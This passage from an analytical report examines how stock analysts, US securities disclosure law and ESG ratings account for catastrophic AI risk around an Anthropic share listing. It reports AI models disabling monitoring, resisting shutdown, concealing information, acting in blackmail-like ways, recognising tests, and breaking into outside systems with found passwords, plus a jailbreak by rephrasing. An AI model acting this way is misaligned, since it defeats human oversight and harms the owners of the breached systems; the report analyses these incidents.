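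An analyst who relies on Malek's comparison with CrowdStrike also assumes that the developer will notice a failure quickly and be able to stop it. Safety researchers doubt this about more capable systems. CrowdStrike's failure was obvious at once, and the company withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, though customers needed days to repair their computers. A misaligned model might hide what it is doing. Boone notes that in October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

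### When the government switches off a model

A more expensive incident for Anthropic came in June 2026, although it did not involve a model escaping. The US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. Roytburg (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* that Amazon researchers had reportedly got Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and had taken the finding to the White House. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were minor and that competitors' models could find them too. The government relaxed the order after about two weeks (Fortune, 2026).

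According to Rolfes's note, Anthropic was then earning revenue at a rate of about $47 billion a year, or $1.8 billion every two weeks. The order must have cost less than that, because it applied only to the newest models, but even a tenth of that would be about 25 times the estimated clean-up cost at OpenAI. The loss to shareholders depended much more on how the government reacted than on how dangerous the model's behaviour was. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Roytburg that investors should have expected this, since governments will take an interest in anything powerful enough to scare people.

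A worse incident could lead to a much longer ban. The law firm BCLP quotes Yale professors who imagine a public AI model "going rogue" and damaging financial markets or national security systems, which would make a national moratorium on similar AI necessary. If a moratorium delayed all of a developer's cash by one year, shareholders would lose about 11%, as in the table. They would probably lose more, because the developer would still owe money for chips and data centres.

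Some regulation may help a large developer by reassuring customers or burdening smaller competitors. Anthropic's shares closed above $100 for the first time on 30 November, after Dario Amodei proposed a framework for regulating AI. But investors were also expecting a cybersecurity announcement from the company, so the rise is weak evidence that they welcomed the proposal.

### What analysts measured when they valued Anthropic

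Morningstar's analysts published three valuations of Anthropic ten days before its shares began trading. *Why Morningstar Thinks Anthropic Is Worth $1.7 Trillion* (Khan, 2026) gives the assumptions behind each.

| Case | Value | Yearly revenue growth for five years | Ratio of price to 2027 sales | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | $500 billion | 22% | 6 | Businesses adopt AI slowly and models improve more gradually |
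| Base | $1.7 trillion | 47% | 13 | Existing customers spend more and new ones sign up |
| Bull | $3 trillion | over 60% | 26 | Businesses adopt AI quickly and Anthropic takes customers from competitors |

These cases differ mostly in adoption, and none of them depends on whether the models are safe. If anything, the valuation is higher in the more dangerous cases. In the bear case, models improve slowly, which would reassure most people who fear losing control of AI. In the bull case, Anthropic's software takes 14% of all spending on software and IT services within five years, so its agents would presumably have access to a large share of the world's business systems.

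In *3 Key Questions Anthropic IPO Investors Should Ask*, Khan and Hawthorne (2026) reduced the decision to whether businesses keep adopting AI, whether models keep improving, and whether Anthropic can keep the value it creates. They expected revenue of almost $360 billion in 2031. Investors had told them about other worries, including governance, computing bills and how fast Anthropic spends cash.

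In June, Rolfes scored several developers out of ten. Revenue quality makes up 25% of the score, capital efficiency, governance and durability of competitive advantage make up 20% each, and independence in computing makes up 15%. Anthropic scored 8.2, xAI and SpaceX 5.0, and OpenAI 4.8. Safe Superintelligence, whose only declared aim is to build a safe superintelligence, scored 2.3 because it had no revenue.

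None of the five categories measures safety. The governance category comes closest, but it covers Anthropic's legal structure and who controls it, which affect shareholders' rights and the timing of the listing. Adding safety might not change the ranking. If it counted for a tenth of the total, a zero would lower Anthropic's score only to 7.4, while full marks would raise xAI and SpaceX only to 5.5.

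Brokerage analysts began covering Anthropic the day its shares started trading. Chittum reported the price targets from Needham, Canaccord Genuity and Wedbush. The Citizens target comes from 金融界's *Citizens Bank首次覆盖Anthropic 给予跑赢大盘评级及125美元目标价* (2026).

| Firm | Price target | Above the $83 offer price | Main argument for buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needham | $150 | 81% | Unprecedented revenue growth and demand for coding agents |
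| Canaccord Genuity | $135 | 63% | Potential to become one of the leading business technology companies |
| Citizens | $125 | 51% | All seven founders still there, safety built into models, ability to use many chips, large market |
| Wedbush | $120 | 45% | Large market at an early stage of adoption |

Wedbush's case also relied on continued spending by the large cloud companies, according to EconoTimes' *Wedbush Initiates Anthropic Coverage With Outperform Rating, Sets $120 Target* (2026). Baird's Rob Oliver called Anthropic a "vehicle for our boldest dreams and deepest fears", but he recommended the shares because he expected a strong year for AI adoption. His target was 13% above the market price.

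Patrick Walravens at Citizens seems to have taken misbehaving models more seriously than the other brokers did. He listed unintended model behaviour as one of three main risks, alongside price competition and Anthropic's commitments to buy $901 billion of computing. But clients can't tell from the list how likely he thinks each risk is, or how much it lowers his target. An analyst could have written the same list whether he put the chance of unintended behaviour ruining Anthropic at 1% or 20%.

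### Why sell ratings are missing

By 1 December at least a dozen analysts rated Anthropic a buy, three were neutral and none recommended selling, according to FactSet data cited by MarketWatch. The lack of sell ratings is not very surprising, because only about 5% of analysts' ratings on large American companies are sells. If each of 15 analysts independently had a 5% chance of issuing one, there would be a 46% chance of seeing none.

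The investor Paul Kedrosky told Axios in February that banks were keeping quiet about their worries over AI because they wanted to manage the developers' stock market listings. Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley were already discussing Anthropic's listing by June, according to Rolfes, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were also leading OpenAI's. Even a 1% fee on the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised would give the banks $813 million to share. An analyst whose employer hopes to sell OpenAI's shares next year has little to gain by arguing that frontier AI could destroy the companies that make it.

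This conflict probably doesn't explain the earliest notes on Anthropic. Under long-standing US rules, a bank that underwrites a listing must wait at least ten days before publishing research on the company. Citizens, Wedbush, Needham and Canaccord all published within a week, so they probably had no part in the sale. They may have hoped for work on later sales, and their analysts still depend on access to Anthropic's executives. But Morningstar and PitchBook don't underwrite shares, and safety barely affects their numbers either. This suggests that the usual way of valuing companies would leave out catastrophes even if no analyst had a conflict of interest.

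### Adding a case in which the shares are worthless

Morningstar's valuation can easily accommodate a catastrophe. Give a 10% chance to a state in which Anthropic is worth nothing, because of extinction, a permanent ban or ruinous lawsuits, and a 90% chance to the base case:

0.9 × $1.7 trillion + 0.1 × $0 = $1.53 trillion

An investor with those beliefs should pay at most $1.53 trillion, and less if they also want a risk premium. The reduction of $170 billion is more than twice what Anthropic raised in its listing. But $1.53 trillion is still well within Morningstar's range of $500 billion to $3 trillion, and a reader who saw only that number could not tell that it included a 10% chance of disaster. Among the brokers, Canaccord's target of $135 is 10% below Needham's $150.

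The calculation assumes that shareholders get nothing from the start in the bad state. As in the earlier example, the same chance spread over ten years would reduce the company's value slightly less, and a danger that never ends would reduce it more. Rolfes worked out what Anthropic would have to earn to be worth $965 billion, using the 12% discount rate and long-run growth of 3%. With a 10% chance of ruin in every decade, the same earnings would be worth about 15% less, or roughly $820 billion.

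The expected loss also depends on how the risk of ruin varies between scenarios. Suppose an analyst gives Morningstar's bear, base and bull cases probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, which makes Anthropic worth $1.725 trillion on average. Suppose also that the chance of ruin is zero in the bear case, 10% in the base case and 20% in the bull case, because faster progress brings more danger. The overall chance of ruin is still 10%, but the average value falls by almost 14%, to $1.49 trillion, because ruin is most likely in the case where shareholders have the most to lose.

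An analyst could reply that adoption affects the valuation more. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the bull case to the bear case lowers the average by $250 billion, while a 10% chance of losing the base-case value lowers it by $170 billion. An analyst with limited time may therefore do better to study customers than catastrophic risk. But leaving out a chance of ruin can only make the valuation too high, whereas a mistake about adoption could skew it in either direction.

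Anthropic's offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, 12% less than Morningstar's base case. An investor who accepted Morningstar's forecast but saw a 12% chance of losing everything would have found that price fair. There is no sign that buyers reasoned this way, and new shares often sell below analysts' estimates. Still, someone with a fairly high p(doom) could have bought shares without contradicting their own beliefs.

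### Safety as an advantage and as a cost

Analysts treat Anthropic's safety work as both a competitive strength and a business risk. Khan's *Chasing New Frontiers* (2026), Morningstar's full company report, lists "safety alignment training" among the main sources of Anthropic's competitive advantage, which Khan expected to bring above-normal returns for the next ten years. Walravens also listed safety among Anthropic's strengths. But Khan and Hawthorne observed that Anthropic might lose substantial revenue and fall behind competitors by holding back models such as Claude Mythos. Rolfes advised investors to watch for the same problem.

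Both views can be correct, because customers pay for only some kinds of safety. A bank that lets an AI agent handle its accounts will pay more for one that follows instructions and doesn't leak data. The same bank gains little extra if Anthropic's future models don't try to escape human control, since everyone else would share that benefit, including banks that bought a cheaper model. So the competitive advantage is likely to come mostly from reliability and security, which can improve while the chance of a catastrophe stays the same.

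Khan also lists "recursive model development", the use of AI models to help build better ones, among the main sources of Anthropic's advantage. This practice worries Evan Hubinger most. Morningstar thinks more highly of the company because of it, but the valuation does not include the danger Hubinger associates with it.

The cost of a delay is also easier to measure than the losses it prevents. Suppose holding a model back for three months costs $5 billion in profit, and a serious accident would cost shareholders $200 billion. The delay is worth it to them if it lowers the chance of the accident by more than 2.5 percentage points. The lost profit appears in the next quarterly results, but nobody can observe an accident that didn't happen. Over many decisions, analysts will tend to see safety as a cost even when it saves shareholders money. They may tolerate short delays, as Wedbush did after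 Anthropic postponed training its next model, without any view of how much risk those delays remove.

### The larger technology groups and their lenders

Analysts have even less reason to study AI safety at Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, because most of these groups' profits come from advertising, software and cloud computing. If frontier models make up 10% of a group's value and an accident halves their worth, the group's shares fall by 5%. The same accident would halve the share price of a company that sells only frontier models. Analysts who cover the three groups therefore tend to concentrate on sales growth and whether spending on data centres will pay off.

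Investors in large technology companies do react when they think an AI failure will help a competitor. In February 2023, an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard contained a wrong answer about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in one day. The mistake harmed nobody, but investors took it as a sign that Microsoft might be ahead in AI search. An embarrassing product error can cost shareholders far more than a hack that shows a developer losing control of its models.

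SpaceX depends much more on frontier AI, yet analysts who question its value also focus on money. Keith Snyder of CFRA objected to the share price, and Rolfes criticized xAI's valuation of 78 times its yearly revenue, compared with about 20 times for Anthropic. Rolfes also noted that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing. Either company can end the contract with 90 days' notice. If a safety failure forced Anthropic to close, SpaceX could lose $15 billion a year in revenue even if its own models had not failed.

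Lenders care mainly about failures that could stop a company from paying its debts. A 30% fall in Anthropic's market value would hurt shareholders badly but needn't prevent repayment. A year-long ban might, because Anthropic has promised to buy computing worth about 17 times its expected 2026 revenue. If lenders think there is a 1% chance each year of a shutdown that leads to default and costs them 60% of their money, they would need about 0.6 percentage points of extra interest a year to compensate. Alphabet could still pay its lenders from advertising profits during the same ban on its AI models. So a credit analyst who takes survivable AI accidents seriously should demand more interest from a specialised developer than from a diversified group, even if both train equally dangerous models.

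### Harms that stay out of the forecast

A harm affects a company's cash forecast only if the company could lose money from it, for example because customers leave, courts award damages or governments impose bans. Analysts can therefore include fraud, leaked data, deleted files and cyberattacks on identifiable victims fairly easily, although a company rarely pays for all the damage it causes. The insurer Parametrix estimated that CrowdStrike's faulty update cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, but software contracts usually limit what customers can recover, and most of the affected companies bore their own losses.

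Analysts find it much harder to include harms in their forecasts when nobody can trace them to one developer. Suppose a terrorist uses several AI models, some of them downloaded for free, to design a pathogen. Investigators may never find out which model contributed the crucial step, and a court might blame only the terrorist. Each developer's analysts could reasonably forecast no legal liability, even if everyone agreed that AI had made the attack possible.

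Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, so they bear only part of the largest harms. If Anthropic caused $10 trillion of damage, its shareholders would lose the $1.5 trillion the company was worth at the offer price, and the victims could not claim the remaining $8.5 trillion from them. A 1% chance of such a disaster costs the world $100 billion on average but costs shareholders at most $15 billion. The legal scholar Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. He showed that people and companies who could not pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it.

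Extinction and an ordinary bankruptcy look the same in a company's valuation, because both leave its shares worth nothing. An analyst who assigns a 5% chance to a lawsuit that wipes out an AI developer will take the same amount off its share price as one who assigns a 5% chance to a catastrophe that kills everyone.

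## What companies must disclose about catastrophic risk

Securities law requires a company that sells shares to the American public to describe its material risks in a prospectus filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If the company leaves one out, buyers can sue. No rule requires analysts to include extinction in a valuation.

### The legal test of materiality

The Supreme Court defined materiality in 1976 in *TSC Industries v. Northway*, a case about what shareholders should have been told before voting to sell their company's assets. An omitted fact is material if a reasonable investor would very likely see it as significantly changing the "total mix" of available information. The Court rejected a looser test, which would have covered anything an investor *might* find important, because it feared companies would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information".

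*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) extended the test to events that may never happen. Basic, a manufacturer, had denied three times that it was in merger talks, and shareholders who sold in the meantime missed the higher price the buyer later paid. The Court told judges to weigh the probability of such an event against its magnitude for the company. A merger can be material even while it is still unlikely, because it would end the company's independent existence.

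The test concerns magnitude for the company, and shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth. A tiny chance of extinction is therefore not automatically material, as it would be if the possible loss were unlimited. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic's offering, a 0.01% chance that the shares become worthless costs shareholders $150 million on average. A 5% chance costs $75 billion and a 10% chance $150 billion. SEC staff use 5% as a rough starting point when they judge errors in a company's accounts, though they warn against relying on it alone. By that threshold, extinction risk is immaterial on Yann LeCun's estimate, borderline on the median researcher's and material on Evan Hubinger's.

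A company isn't excused from disclosing a risk because experts disagree about it. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), doctors had told a drug company that some patients lost their sense of smell after using its cold remedy. The company argued that it didn't have to disclose the reports because there were too few to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument, because investors often act on evidence that wouldn't satisfy a scientist and the remedy brought in about 70% of the company's sales. The Court added that a handful of reports isn't always material, and that their source and content matter. A warning from the head of alignment science at the AI company selling the shares would presumably count for more than one from an outsider.

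Another reason extinction fits the test awkwardly is that it would wipe out every company's shares, so it gives an investor little reason to avoid Anthropic's in particular. The State of AI, a website that discussed the problem before Anthropic filed, suggested that good lawyers could defend calling extinction either the most material risk factor ever or a category error. A disaster with survivors is much easier to classify, because lawsuits and bans would hit the developer responsible harder than other companies, and its shareholders would want to have known of the danger.

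### Why companies warn about almost everything

SEC rules call for a section on the "risk factors" that make an investment speculative or risky. The rules discourage warnings that would apply to any company, and they require a short summary if the section is longer than 15 pages. Many companies far exceed that length because disclosing a risk also protects them.

Buyers in a public offering can sue if the prospectus misstates a material fact or omits one that it should have included, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Suppose an accident with a model cut Anthropic's share price from $83 to $50, and a court found that the prospectus had wrongly omitted the danger. Buyers could claim up to $33 a share, or about $32 billion for the 980 million shares sold. Even a one-in-10,000 chance of such a claim would cost $3.2 million on average, while adding a paragraph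 of warnings costs almost nothing.

Companies therefore have good reason to list dangers they consider remote, and analysts can infer little about a risk's probability from the fact that it is listed. Alarming language can put off buyers, which gives companies some reason for restraint. But because Hubinger had already published his estimate, leaving out the subject would have been hard for Anthropic to defend in court.

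A warning protects a company much less if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network had exposed users' private data. Its parent, Alphabet, then told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. The same court let a similar case against Facebook proceed in 2023. Facebook had warned that outsiders could misuse its users' data, even though the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. The Supreme Court agreed to review that decision but dismissed the case in 2024 without ruling on it.

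### What Anthropic told buyers

Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page October prospectus. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes in full the sentence that received the most attention. In it, Anthropic reports that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers don't build and operate it with appropriate safeguards, particularly if people misuse or weaponise it or let it act with great autonomy.

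Read strictly, the sentence commits Anthropic to very little, because it is true as long as somebody has raised the concern, whether the chance of extinction is one in a million or one in two. It contains no estimate of that chance, although Dario Amodei has published his own. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the AI risk blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He thinks the company played down the danger to sound as normal as possible.

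Anthropic is much more specific about its own models. *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) and DMNews both describe misbehaviour the company has already observed. The table separates such events from dangers that remain hypothetical.

| Subject | Already happened | Could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Models tried to resist shutdown, concealed or manipulated information, and behaved in ways resembling blackmail | Systems do harm on their own and at scale |
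| Hacking | Four models broke into real outside systems during security tests | A serious incident at any developer brings a backlash against the whole industry |
| Weapons | The most capable models showed abilities that could help people make chemical or biological weapons | Someone uses a model to make one |
| Safeguards | Some have failed to stop misuse or misbehaviour | More fail, or become outdated as threats change |
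| Oversight | Models got better at evading some safety techniques, partly by hiding their aims | Anthropic becomes less able to measure how well its models are aligned |
| AI research by AI | Models write a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and do some of its safety research | Flaws pass from one model to the next |

In one of the hacking incidents, according to Mills, a model found a password and used it to gain administrator access. It then collected more passwords and login details, changed system settings and looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that any of the four models had pursued a goal beyond its assigned task or tried to evade oversight. If that is right, the incidents are better evidence of poor containment than of hostile aims in the models. Customers and regulators may not care much about the difference when a model breaks into their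 systems.

The wording about resistance to shutdown may have changed before publication. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), a Reuters report on a September draft, said that the models "could" resist shutdown. Mills and DMNews, writing after the October filing, say that models have done so. The reporters may have paraphrased the same passage differently, but the Alphabet and Facebook cases gave Anthropic's lawyers a strong reason to prefer the past tense.

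Anthropic also warned in the draft that models may recognise when they are being tested, and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". For example, suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises nine out of ten tests, its testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.1% of them, a tenth of the true rate. An investor who relies on a developer's reassuring test results is therefore assuming that the model did not recognise the tests.

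Anthropic admits that its models may improve faster than its safety measures. The commentator P.M. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO statement*, quotes the company as saying it may not notice a significant acceleration in its own development "until after it has occurred". Errors in current models could also spread to their successors and compound in ways that are hard to detect. Yet Mowshowitz reads the use of AI to build better AI as the core of the business plan, because Anthropic also says it will lose to its competitors unless it does this. Anthropic is therefore asking investors to fund a process that it says it may be unable to monitor.

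A prospectus is about losses to investors, so when Anthropic describes a danger to the public, it usually goes on to state the consequence for its business. Ortutay quotes it as saying that inadequate safety measures could lead to "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". The State of AI had predicted that public dangers would be presented as business risks in this way. Anthropic states on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it is a public benefit corporation and has to balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects. That duty governs how directors run the company, but it doesn't add to what the SEC requires in a prospectus.

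### What other developers disclose

SpaceX used about 38 of the 277 pages (14%) in the main body of its prospectus for risk factors, according to The Straits Times, compared with 28% at Anthropic by Ortutay's count. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to include warnings this extreme, which implies that SpaceX had not done so a few months earlier. Yet Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has publicly put the chance that AI goes disastrously wrong at 10 to 20%, close to Amodei's range.

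The length of a company's risk disclosure is a poor measure of danger. By Mills's count, Anthropic wrote 69,800 words on risk factors and Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, wrote 50,400. Meta wrote 15,600 when it listed in 2012.

The largest technology groups said far less about loss of control in the annual reports they filed in 2025. Alphabet and Meta warned about harmful or inaccurate output, discrimination, copyright, privacy and security. Microsoft came somewhat closer by acknowledging that poor development practices could harm society as well as its customers. Amazon mentioned AI mainly in connection with competition and regulation. None of the four listed misalignment or loss of control as a separate risk factor. These reports all predate the hacking incidents of 2026.

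Their silence doesn't show that their executives think the danger is negligible. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed the same 2023 statement on extinction as Amodei. But Alphabet earns most of its money from other businesses, so its lawyers can argue more easily that an accident with a frontier model would be immaterial to the group. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an accident halves the value of a group's frontier models and costs its shareholders 5%. If the chance of the accident is 10%, their expected loss is 0.5%, well below the 5% yardstick. A specialised developer would lose half its value in the same accident, so its shareholders' expected loss is 5%, equal to the yardstick. Two companies can therefore train equally dangerous models and have very different duties to disclose the danger. OpenAI has published no risk factors, because it is still private and filed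 its draft confidentially.

In 2025 Lucas Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues analysed more than 30,000 annual reports filed by over 7,000 American-listed companies. The share that mentioned any AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024. Companies most often named legal and competitive risks, and they gave increasing attention to cyberattacks, fraud and technical failures. But many wrote in general terms and didn't explain what they were doing about the risks.

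### Whether disclosure is enough

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Amodei the day after Anthropic filed. DMNews reports that she argued the risks needed closer examination before they became tied to public markets. According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注*, she asked whether Anthropic's safety controls matched its models' abilities, how the money from the listing would affect the danger, and how much revenue growth came from customers with no investment or financing ties to the company. She asked for answers by 3 November. On the eve of the listing, she was still complaining publicly that Anthropic had failed to answer for the risks.

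Warren combined two objections that need different remedies. Common Dreams' *Warren Warns AI Giant Could Leave 'Americans Holding the Bag'* (2026) takes its headline from her concern that savers could bear the losses. Scherer (2026), in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic’s IPO to Protect the Public*, makes a similar case, based mainly on Anthropic's spending commitments and the lack of a formal audit of its 2026 results. Better accounts would address much of this financial concern, but they would not make the models safer.

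The SEC has limited power to act on the safety objection. It can hold up an offering if the prospectus is incomplete or misleading, but it doesn't judge whether the investment is wise or the product safe. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus states that no regulator has "approved or disapproved of these securities". Some states used to review whether an offering was a sound investment. In 1980 Massachusetts barred its residents from buying shares in Apple's listing because regulators thought the price too high, and those residents missed the large gains that followed. In 1996 Congress ended most such reviews for shares listed on national exchanges.

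Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Research, defends the present system. He told Ortutay that clear warnings let people decide for themselves whether to risk their money, which he considers a strength of American markets. On that view, the prospectus served its purpose, because investors had the warnings and still bought $81.3 billion of shares. Blocking the listing would also have left the public knowing less, because a private Anthropic would not have had to publish these 93 pages.

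This defence works for people who chose the shares and stand to lose only money. Savers in index funds may soon own Anthropic shares without having read its prospectus. People who own no shares would still suffer from an engineered pandemic, and they do not consent to that risk just because investors were warned. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, therefore proposes a second prospectus on the risks to everyone else. This could inform voters and regulators, but it would not by itself let anyone outside the company refuse the risk.

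### Whether the warnings can inform a price

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) suggested that the breadth of Anthropic's warnings shows how hard it is for public investors to judge the company. A warning can help investors only if a company is more likely to issue it when the danger is real.

Suppose an investor thinks there is a 5% chance that Anthropic's models are seriously dangerous. If the company would include a general warning 95% of the time when its models are seriously dangerous and 90% of the time when they aren't, reading the warning should raise the investor's estimate only to 5.3%. Now suppose the investor learns that four models broke into outside systems, and thinks this would happen 50% of the time at a company with seriously dangerous models and 20% of the time at any other. The estimate rises from 5% to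 almost 12%. These probabilities are invented, but they show why a specific incident can change an investor's estimate more than many pages of general warnings.

Research on ordinary risk factors is consistent with this. In 2016 the accounting researchers Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu measured how often companies included names, numbers and places in their risk factors. Share prices reacted more strongly to more specific risk factors, and analysts seemed better able to judge the companies' risk. *Lazy Prices* (2020), by Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen, compared each company's report with its previous one. Shares in companies that changed their wording later earned lower returns than shares in companies that mostly repeated themselves, and changes to risk factors were especially informative about future returns. Investors barely reacted when the reports came out,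 apparently because few compared the texts.

Neither study concerns AI catastrophes, and neither could find evidence of extinction risk in returns. But they suggest that Anthropic's first prospectus is less useful to an analyst than its later reports will be, because there is no earlier edition to compare it with. Investors might learn more from a new sentence about loss of control in Alphabet's annual report than they did from the same sentence in Anthropic's prospectus, because Anthropic's staff had been saying it for years.

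Figures would help investors more than new wording would. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said in the draft that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and didn't disclose how much it was spending. Elsewhere, the company has said that about 6% of its computing for AI research went to safety work in one sample week in July. If investors had that figure every quarter, they could see whether safety work was keeping pace with the rest of the research.

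On the same day as Warren's letter, three House Democrats wrote to five companies, including Anthropic, according to 杨. They asked for a list of incidents in which a model had escaped control or someone had bypassed its safeguards. They also asked to be told of new incidents within 48 hours, or 24 hours if critical infrastructure was involved. The letter created no legal duty. Listed companies already have to report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, but that rule covers damage to their own systems and data. It might not require a developer to report that its model had broken into someone else's computers.

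## How ESG ratings and reporting standards classify AI safety

Many fund managers pay ESG raters to read company documents. A rater scores each company on subjects such as water use, bribery and product safety, then combines the scores into one rating. Morningstar's Sustainalytics published a rating of Anthropic in the week the company's shares began trading.

### How Sustainalytics builds a rating

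The rating estimates how much of a company's value is at risk from environmental, social and governance problems. Sustainalytics' *Methodology Abstract ESG Risk Ratings* (2024) explains the calculation. For each issue, analysts first estimate the company's exposure, meaning how vulnerable it is to that problem. They then subtract the part of the risk that the company manages through its policies and procedures. The rest is unmanaged risk:

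unmanaged risk = E − (E × m × s)

E is the company's exposure, m is the share of the risk that companies in its industry could manage in principle, and s is how well this company manages it, from 0 to 100%.

In Sustainalytics' example, the average company in an industry has an exposure of 6 to an issue. Analysts judge one company to be 35% more exposed than average, so its exposure is 8.1. They consider 90% of that risk manageable and give the company a management score of 31.9%. The company manages 8.1 × 0.9 × 0.319, or 2.3 points of risk, which leaves 5.8 points unmanaged.

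The final rating is the sum of the unmanaged points for all issues. A total below 10 is negligible, 10 to 20 is low, 20 to 30 is medium, 30 to 40 is high, and 40 or more is severe. The scale is the same in every industry, so an investor can compare a software company with an oil company. The points are not probabilities, and Sustainalytics does not predict how far or when a share price might fall.

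The manageable share, m, is especially hard to set for advanced AI. Sustainalytics sets it in advance for each industry, between 30% and 100%. If m is 90%, a company with a perfect management score reduces an exposure of 8.1 to 0.8. If m is 30%, the same company still has 5.7 points of unmanaged risk. Choosing between these figures for superintelligence would require knowing how much of the alignment problem a company can solve. According to Evan Hubinger, Anthropic does not yet have a plan for solving it.

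### Where a misaligned model would count

Sustainalytics' *ESG Risk Ratings* (2023) describes 22 issues, none of which is specifically about harm to humanity. The closest match for a misbehaving model is "Product Governance", but that issue concerns a company's responsibilities to its clients. "Data Privacy and Cybersecurity" covers personal information and, in some industries, attacks on the company and the security of its products. The Hugging Face break-in fits neither issue well, because OpenAI's own models attacked an outside company.

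"Business Ethics" includes bribery, fraud and conflicts of interest. Analysts can add industry-specific topics to it, such as medical ethics and the arms trade, so they could also add reckless AI development. "E&S Impact of Products and Services" comes closest to covering harm to the public, since it includes a product's social effects during use.

Sustainalytics has an issue called "Resilience", which deals with institutions that could impose costs on the rest of society if they fail. It applies only to finance, where the main concern is that taxpayers may have to rescue a bank, but Sustainalytics could use it as a precedent for a similar issue covering frontier AI developers.

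Sustainalytics also raises a company's exposure score by 6 or 8 points when the company suffers a severe event that is unusual for its industry. It can do the same after a shock that companies did not cause and can barely control, such as the war in Ukraine. An engineered pandemic could affect thousands of ratings this way, but only after it had begun.

The method is also poorly suited to a single overwhelming danger. An industry's exposure to one issue cannot exceed 10, and analysts very rarely judge a company to be more than twice as exposed as its industry, so one issue will hardly ever add more than 20 points. A company with no other problems that left a danger of that size completely unmanaged would be only at the bottom of the medium band.

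### Why Sustainalytics rates Anthropic as high risk

Lupu (2026), in *Anthropic’s High ESG Risk Brings AI Governance Concerns Into Focus*, attributes the rating mainly to product governance, data privacy and cybersecurity, and business ethics. She thinks business ethics, which already weighs heavily in the score, may matter most in the long term.

Lupu's main ethical concern is Anthropic's relationship with its suppliers. Morningstar estimates that the company has committed to buy $819 billion of computing (the broker Citizens cites $901 billion). Nearly $500 billion of this is with suppliers that have AI ambitions of their own, including Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX. Some of them also own shares in Anthropic. A supplier that is also a shareholder and a competitor could profit from overcharging Anthropic even if its own stake lost some value, and outside shareholders would struggle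 to tell whether the price was fair.

This is a reasonable concern for shareholders, but it has little direct connection with loss of control. Caldecott (2026), in *What does Anthropic mean for the safe operating space for AI?*, suggests an indirect one. Anthropic has an incentive to fill its computing capacity because it committed to so much before earning the revenue to pay for it. That could make it more expensive to hold back a model it considered unsafe.

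On product governance, Lupu credits Anthropic with three safeguards: its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will assess and limit the risks of more capable models; a board committee on safety and risk; and certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certification is evidence that Anthropic follows an orderly process, not that its models are aligned. Lupu also notes that the US Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation in September 2026 into potential dangers associated with Anthropic's model Claude.

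Lupu is not surprised by the high rating, because she considers AI developers much more complicated to assess than ordinary business software companies. A separate Sustainalytics report, *Artificial Intelligence and the Real Test of Trust* (2026), compares Anthropic with OpenAI on six dimensions, including "risk and safety". It uses the Hugging Face break-in and the government order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline as case studies. Its stated aim is to help investors spot governance and regulatory problems before they affect revenue or profit margins.

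Its analysts pay less attention to the dangers of frontier models when they discuss the larger technology groups. *The ESG Risks Clouding the Magnificent Seven’s AI Boom* (Richter, 2026) covers emissions, water, staff and local communities, privacy, cybersecurity and business ethics. None of its headings mentions loss of control, although Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all train frontier models and the article appeared five weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation.

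### Whether openness about danger improves a rating

A developer can raise its management score by publishing good policies, since Sustainalytics relies mainly on public information. But if it reports an incident, analysts may lower its management score and raise its exposure. The company in the earlier example has 5.8 points of unmanaged risk. If it publishes stronger safety policies and its management score rises to 50%, its unmanaged risk falls to 4.5. If it then admits that its models broke into another company's systems, and analysts raise its exposure to 9 and lower its management score to 40%, its unmanaged risk returns to 5.8.

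A company that hides a safety incident keeps a better ESG score until someone finds out. Raters reduce the incentive to hide incidents by using news reports and information from regulators and campaign groups as well as company disclosures, but outsiders may never discover a failure inside an AI lab.

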